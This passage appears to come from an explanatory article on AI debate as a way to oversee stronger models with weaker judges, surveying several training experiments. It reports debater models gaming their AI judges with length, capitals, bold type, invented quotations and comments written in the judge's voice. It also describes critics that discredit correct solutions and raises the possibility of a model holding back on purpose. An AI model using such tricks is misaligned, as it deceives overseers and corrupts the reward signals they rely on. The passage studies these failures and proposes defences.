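Bob hacked the judge instead. In early experiments without a word limit, he won nearly every debate by writing at length, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then penalised critiques longer than a set limit of at most 150 words. Bob now often pointed out real gaps in Alice's solutions, but he also quibbled over wording and used bold type and capitals to insist that she had made a catastrophic error. The researchers accept that Bob may lie, because they would keep only Alice's first answer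 after training. Irving and colleagues had hoped that both debaters would try to tell the truth at equilibrium, but here Bob didn't become honest, even though Alice became more accurate.

The researchers also matched Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. Both seemed to stop improving by about 40% of the way through training, with no clear sign of the endless cycling that Barnes and colleagues feared would occur in cross-examination. This is good evidence that training had settled, but not that either was playing as well as possible, because there could be a better strategy that no version from that training run tried.

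In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her peak accuracy was similar to a normal Alice's. This is encouraging but mild evidence about exploration. Early in training, Alice sometimes revealed that she was supposed to be wrong, and a model with a settled aim of its own might be harder to change. The researchers say that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win.

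No theorem guarantees that this protocol works. The judge reads the whole exchange, and the dispute never narrows to a step that the judge can reliably check. The judge also rules only on the final answer. In the 2018 proof, a false step settles the debate, but here Alice can make a mistake and still reach the right number, so the judge may have to solve the problem independently. The experiment mainly tests the assumption that the judge decides the final exchange correctly. That assumption was false, but adding an opponent limited the damage.

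### Better answers with worse verdicts

In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), Alice's accuracy rose while judge hacking got worse. They trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the weaker of two judges. The critic learned to harshly condemn every solution, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In longer debates, the critic would call a solution correct and then attack it in the final turn.

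Training can still make Alice more accurate when most verdicts are wrong, because it responds to differences in reward. Suppose 70% of her solutions are right, and the judge accepts 20% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones. Only about 43% of the verdicts are correct, which is worse than tossing a coin. But a right solution is ten times as likely to win as a wrong one, so training pushes Alice towards right solutions.

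A protocol like this fails completeness badly, since an honest Alice with a correct answer loses four times out of five. It can still be useful for training if the company discards the verdicts and keeps only Alice. But she may find a trick that wins 90% of the time whether or not she is right. Training would then reinforce the trick and barely reward accuracy.

The Google DeepMind team points out that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems before training, and suspects that Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments) for this reason. The two experiments therefore differ in too many ways to show why judge hacking was worse in one than in the other. Both experiments indicate that a critic who gains only by discrediting Alice will learn to discredit correct solutions too.

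### Whether the opponent has to train, and for how many rounds

The proofs assume an opponent who finds a good reply to whatever Alice does. Google DeepMind's early experiments suggest that this assumption matters in practice. When Bob was a fixed model that didn't train alongside Alice, the results were no better than with no opponent.

In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result using a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each question, the group sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 replies to each critique. An open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged every exchange. Picking the highest-scoring of several samples imitates a debater that has learned what the judge scores highly.

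If N solutions are ranked from 1 (worst score) to N (best score), the best of n random draws is the solution with rank r with probability

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

With 50 solutions, the top-scoring one has a 2% chance of being picked in a single draw and about an 18% chance in ten. The researchers could therefore raise the pressure on Alice or Bob separately by drawing more times, without generating more text.

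The experiment used 28 questions about programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, selecting solutions against the judge alone made Alice win more often but answer correctly less often. Adding a critique reversed the fall in accuracy. Selecting the best critiques as well made no detectable difference, so unselected critiques gave nearly all the benefit.

This null result is weak evidence that Bob doesn't need to train. The method can't reveal tricks that a model learns on one question and reuses on thousands of others, and reinforcement learning is good at producing such tricks. A fixed critic may be enough against a slightly optimised Alice but fail once she has learned what it misses. Arcadia Alignment also suspects that the pressure on Alice may have been too low, and its estimates were too noisy to detect a small benefit.

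The evidence on longer debates is even more mixed:

| Experiment | Effect of extra turns |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, standard judge | No advantage from letting Alice reply to Bob |
| Google DeepMind, weakened judge | Alice's reply made up for most of the judge's weakness |
| Arcadia Alignment | Replies helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with formal proofs |
| Wells and colleagues | Brown and colleagues report that extra rounds lowered accuracy |
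| Brown and colleagues | Longer debates slowed the removal of bad habits |

These results aren't necessarily evidence against the theory, in which extra turns make debate more powerful because each round narrows the dispute. In these experiments, each round gave the judge more to read instead. With the weakened judge, for example, Alice used her extra turn partly to write in capitals and accuse Bob.

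Arcadia Alignment's protocols also have no guarantee. The group says it is particularly interested in testing protocols that reward splitting a problem into simpler sub-claims.

### Whether the critic's knowledge reaches the verdict

An opponent who finds a flaw also has to convince the judge. Google DeepMind tested this separately by training Bob with the official answers. Bob learned to label solutions accurately as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when his task was to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

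In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps. They didn't train the models. A stronger model proposed a solution, another copy of it, the critic, chose whether to agree, and a weaker model judged the solution. They concluded that the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

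Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems to the original programming and logic tasks. The scores below are out of 100 and average how well the judge identifies right solutions with how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge who accepted everything would score 37.8 if 60.8% of the solutions were right.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Solution, then more from its author | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
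|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
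| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Debate produces large gains on logic and programming for the strongest pairs, and a single critique helps about as much as a full debate. The mathematics results look better than they are in the headline comparison, because Elasky and colleagues compare debate with letting the author of the solution keep talking, and that extra talking made judges worse at mathematics. Compared with showing the judge only the solution, debate helped one pair out of three.

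A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments commented that the set-up "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", because the critic may agree and nobody has to defend a wrong answer. The researcher also worried that the scoring method favoured debate. Elasky and colleagues replied that debate also raised plain accuracy, for example by 10.8 percentage points for the Gemini pair and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair on programming. This answers the worry about scoring, but they accept that their debates aren't adversarial. No theorem covers the protocol, and they describe their test as a narrow prerequisite of Buhl and colleagues' argument.

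With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it caught) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The questions that critics get wrong are probably harder, which would explain some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly accept what the critic says without checking it. That works well while the critic has no reason to mislead, but a critic rewarded for every rejected solution would soon exploit such a judge, as happened in Wells and colleagues' experiment.

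Human judges may have different weaknesses from small AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports experiments with 507 people, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single expert didn't help. People may therefore do better than the failures of small AI judges suggest. But they were still wrong 42% of the time after reading debates, and the debaters hadn't been trained to fool them.

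### Learning a protocol that has a guarantee

Only one of these experiments used a protocol modelled on a theorem. Guan and Hou trained an Alice and a Bob to play prover-estimator debate, starting from Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They debated multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words, and gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 replaced the human judge. Guan and Hou trained Bob after every batch of debates and Alice after every fifth batch, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues advised.

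Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. With the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's rewards were mostly negative, and her strategy barely changed. The larger models did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. In a debate that Guan and Hou print, Alice's sub-claims have little to do with the claim they should support, and Bob's probabilities are all close to 50%.

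Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives don't match what this kind of training can learn, and that scale alone doesn't explain the problem. They also describe agents that exploit Bob's weaknesses. The evidence for both conclusions is thin, because Alice's strategy hardly changes, which means she hasn't learned to exploit anyone. The simplest explanation is that the models were too small to write sensible sub-claims, which Guan and Hou list among their limitations. They don't think the result refutes the protocol.

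The experiment also departed from the theorem's conditions. Bob learned from true-or-false labels for the sub-claims, whereas the theorem matters most when nobody can supply such labels. Alice's arguments weren't stable, and the debates were too shallow to contain obfuscated arguments. The experiment tests whether training can produce good probabilities and good replies, and shows that training doesn't do so automatically.

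A more capable model might still struggle to learn the honest strategy, because an honest Alice's guaranteed reward is small (1/256 per debate in the earlier example). If her reward varies between debates with a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes about 2,600 debates to distinguish that average from zero (at two standard errors). Bob would also be changing while she learned. Li and colleagues' protocol avoids part of this problem because Bob's procedure is fixed, but none of these experiments used it.

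### Models and people as searchers for dishonest strategies

Unlike human testers, trained debaters can search for winning tricks over an enormous number of games against the actual judge, and they will repeat anything that works, however silly. A person trying to deceive another person would be unlikely to write comments in the judge's voice, but in Google DeepMind's run without an opponent, almost every solution eventually contained such comments.

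Training favors whichever strategy earns reward most easily. If capital letters and long critiques sway the judge, Bob has little incentive to learn anything subtler. None of the tricks reported in these experiments was an obfuscated argument, but this doesn't show that obfuscated arguments are rare, because the debaters had easier ways to win. They might appear only after designers fix the judge's cruder weaknesses.

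Sampling can also miss rare tricks. If a model would produce some trick once in 10,000 attempts, 50 samples have about a 0.5% chance of including it. Reinforcement learning can develop a rare trick gradually, but only if the early, clumsy versions already earn more reward than the alternatives.

People can work out why the dishonest side did well in a single puzzling debate, as Barnes and Christiano did with the argument about water pipes. But human testers get tired, play few games and know little about the quirks of a particular AI judge. They may also stop looking too early, as Michael and colleagues feared their own testers had.

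Using both testers and models would find more tricks than using either alone, but it still wouldn't cover a whole class of strategies. When the search stops finding new tricks, there may be none left. The testers may also have failed to think of one, or a model may have stalled or avoided the trick on purpose. The record of wins and losses can look the same in all of these cases.

Some of the debaters' tricks suggest rules that would exclude a whole class of tricks. Software could strip bold type and capitals from everything the judge reads, which would stop every trick that relies on them. With the weakened judge, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution, but software could check quotations against the original, as it did in the 2023 debates about stories. These rules would restrict honest critics less than a word limit does, since a word limit also cuts short explanations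 of subtle errors.

No such filter can catch a false claim that step 14 of a calculation is wrong. To catch it, the judge has to check step 14, and the rules have to make the verdict depend on that check. Google DeepMind's protocol has no such rule, and Guan and Hou's models were too small to show whether capable debaters would learn to play under one.
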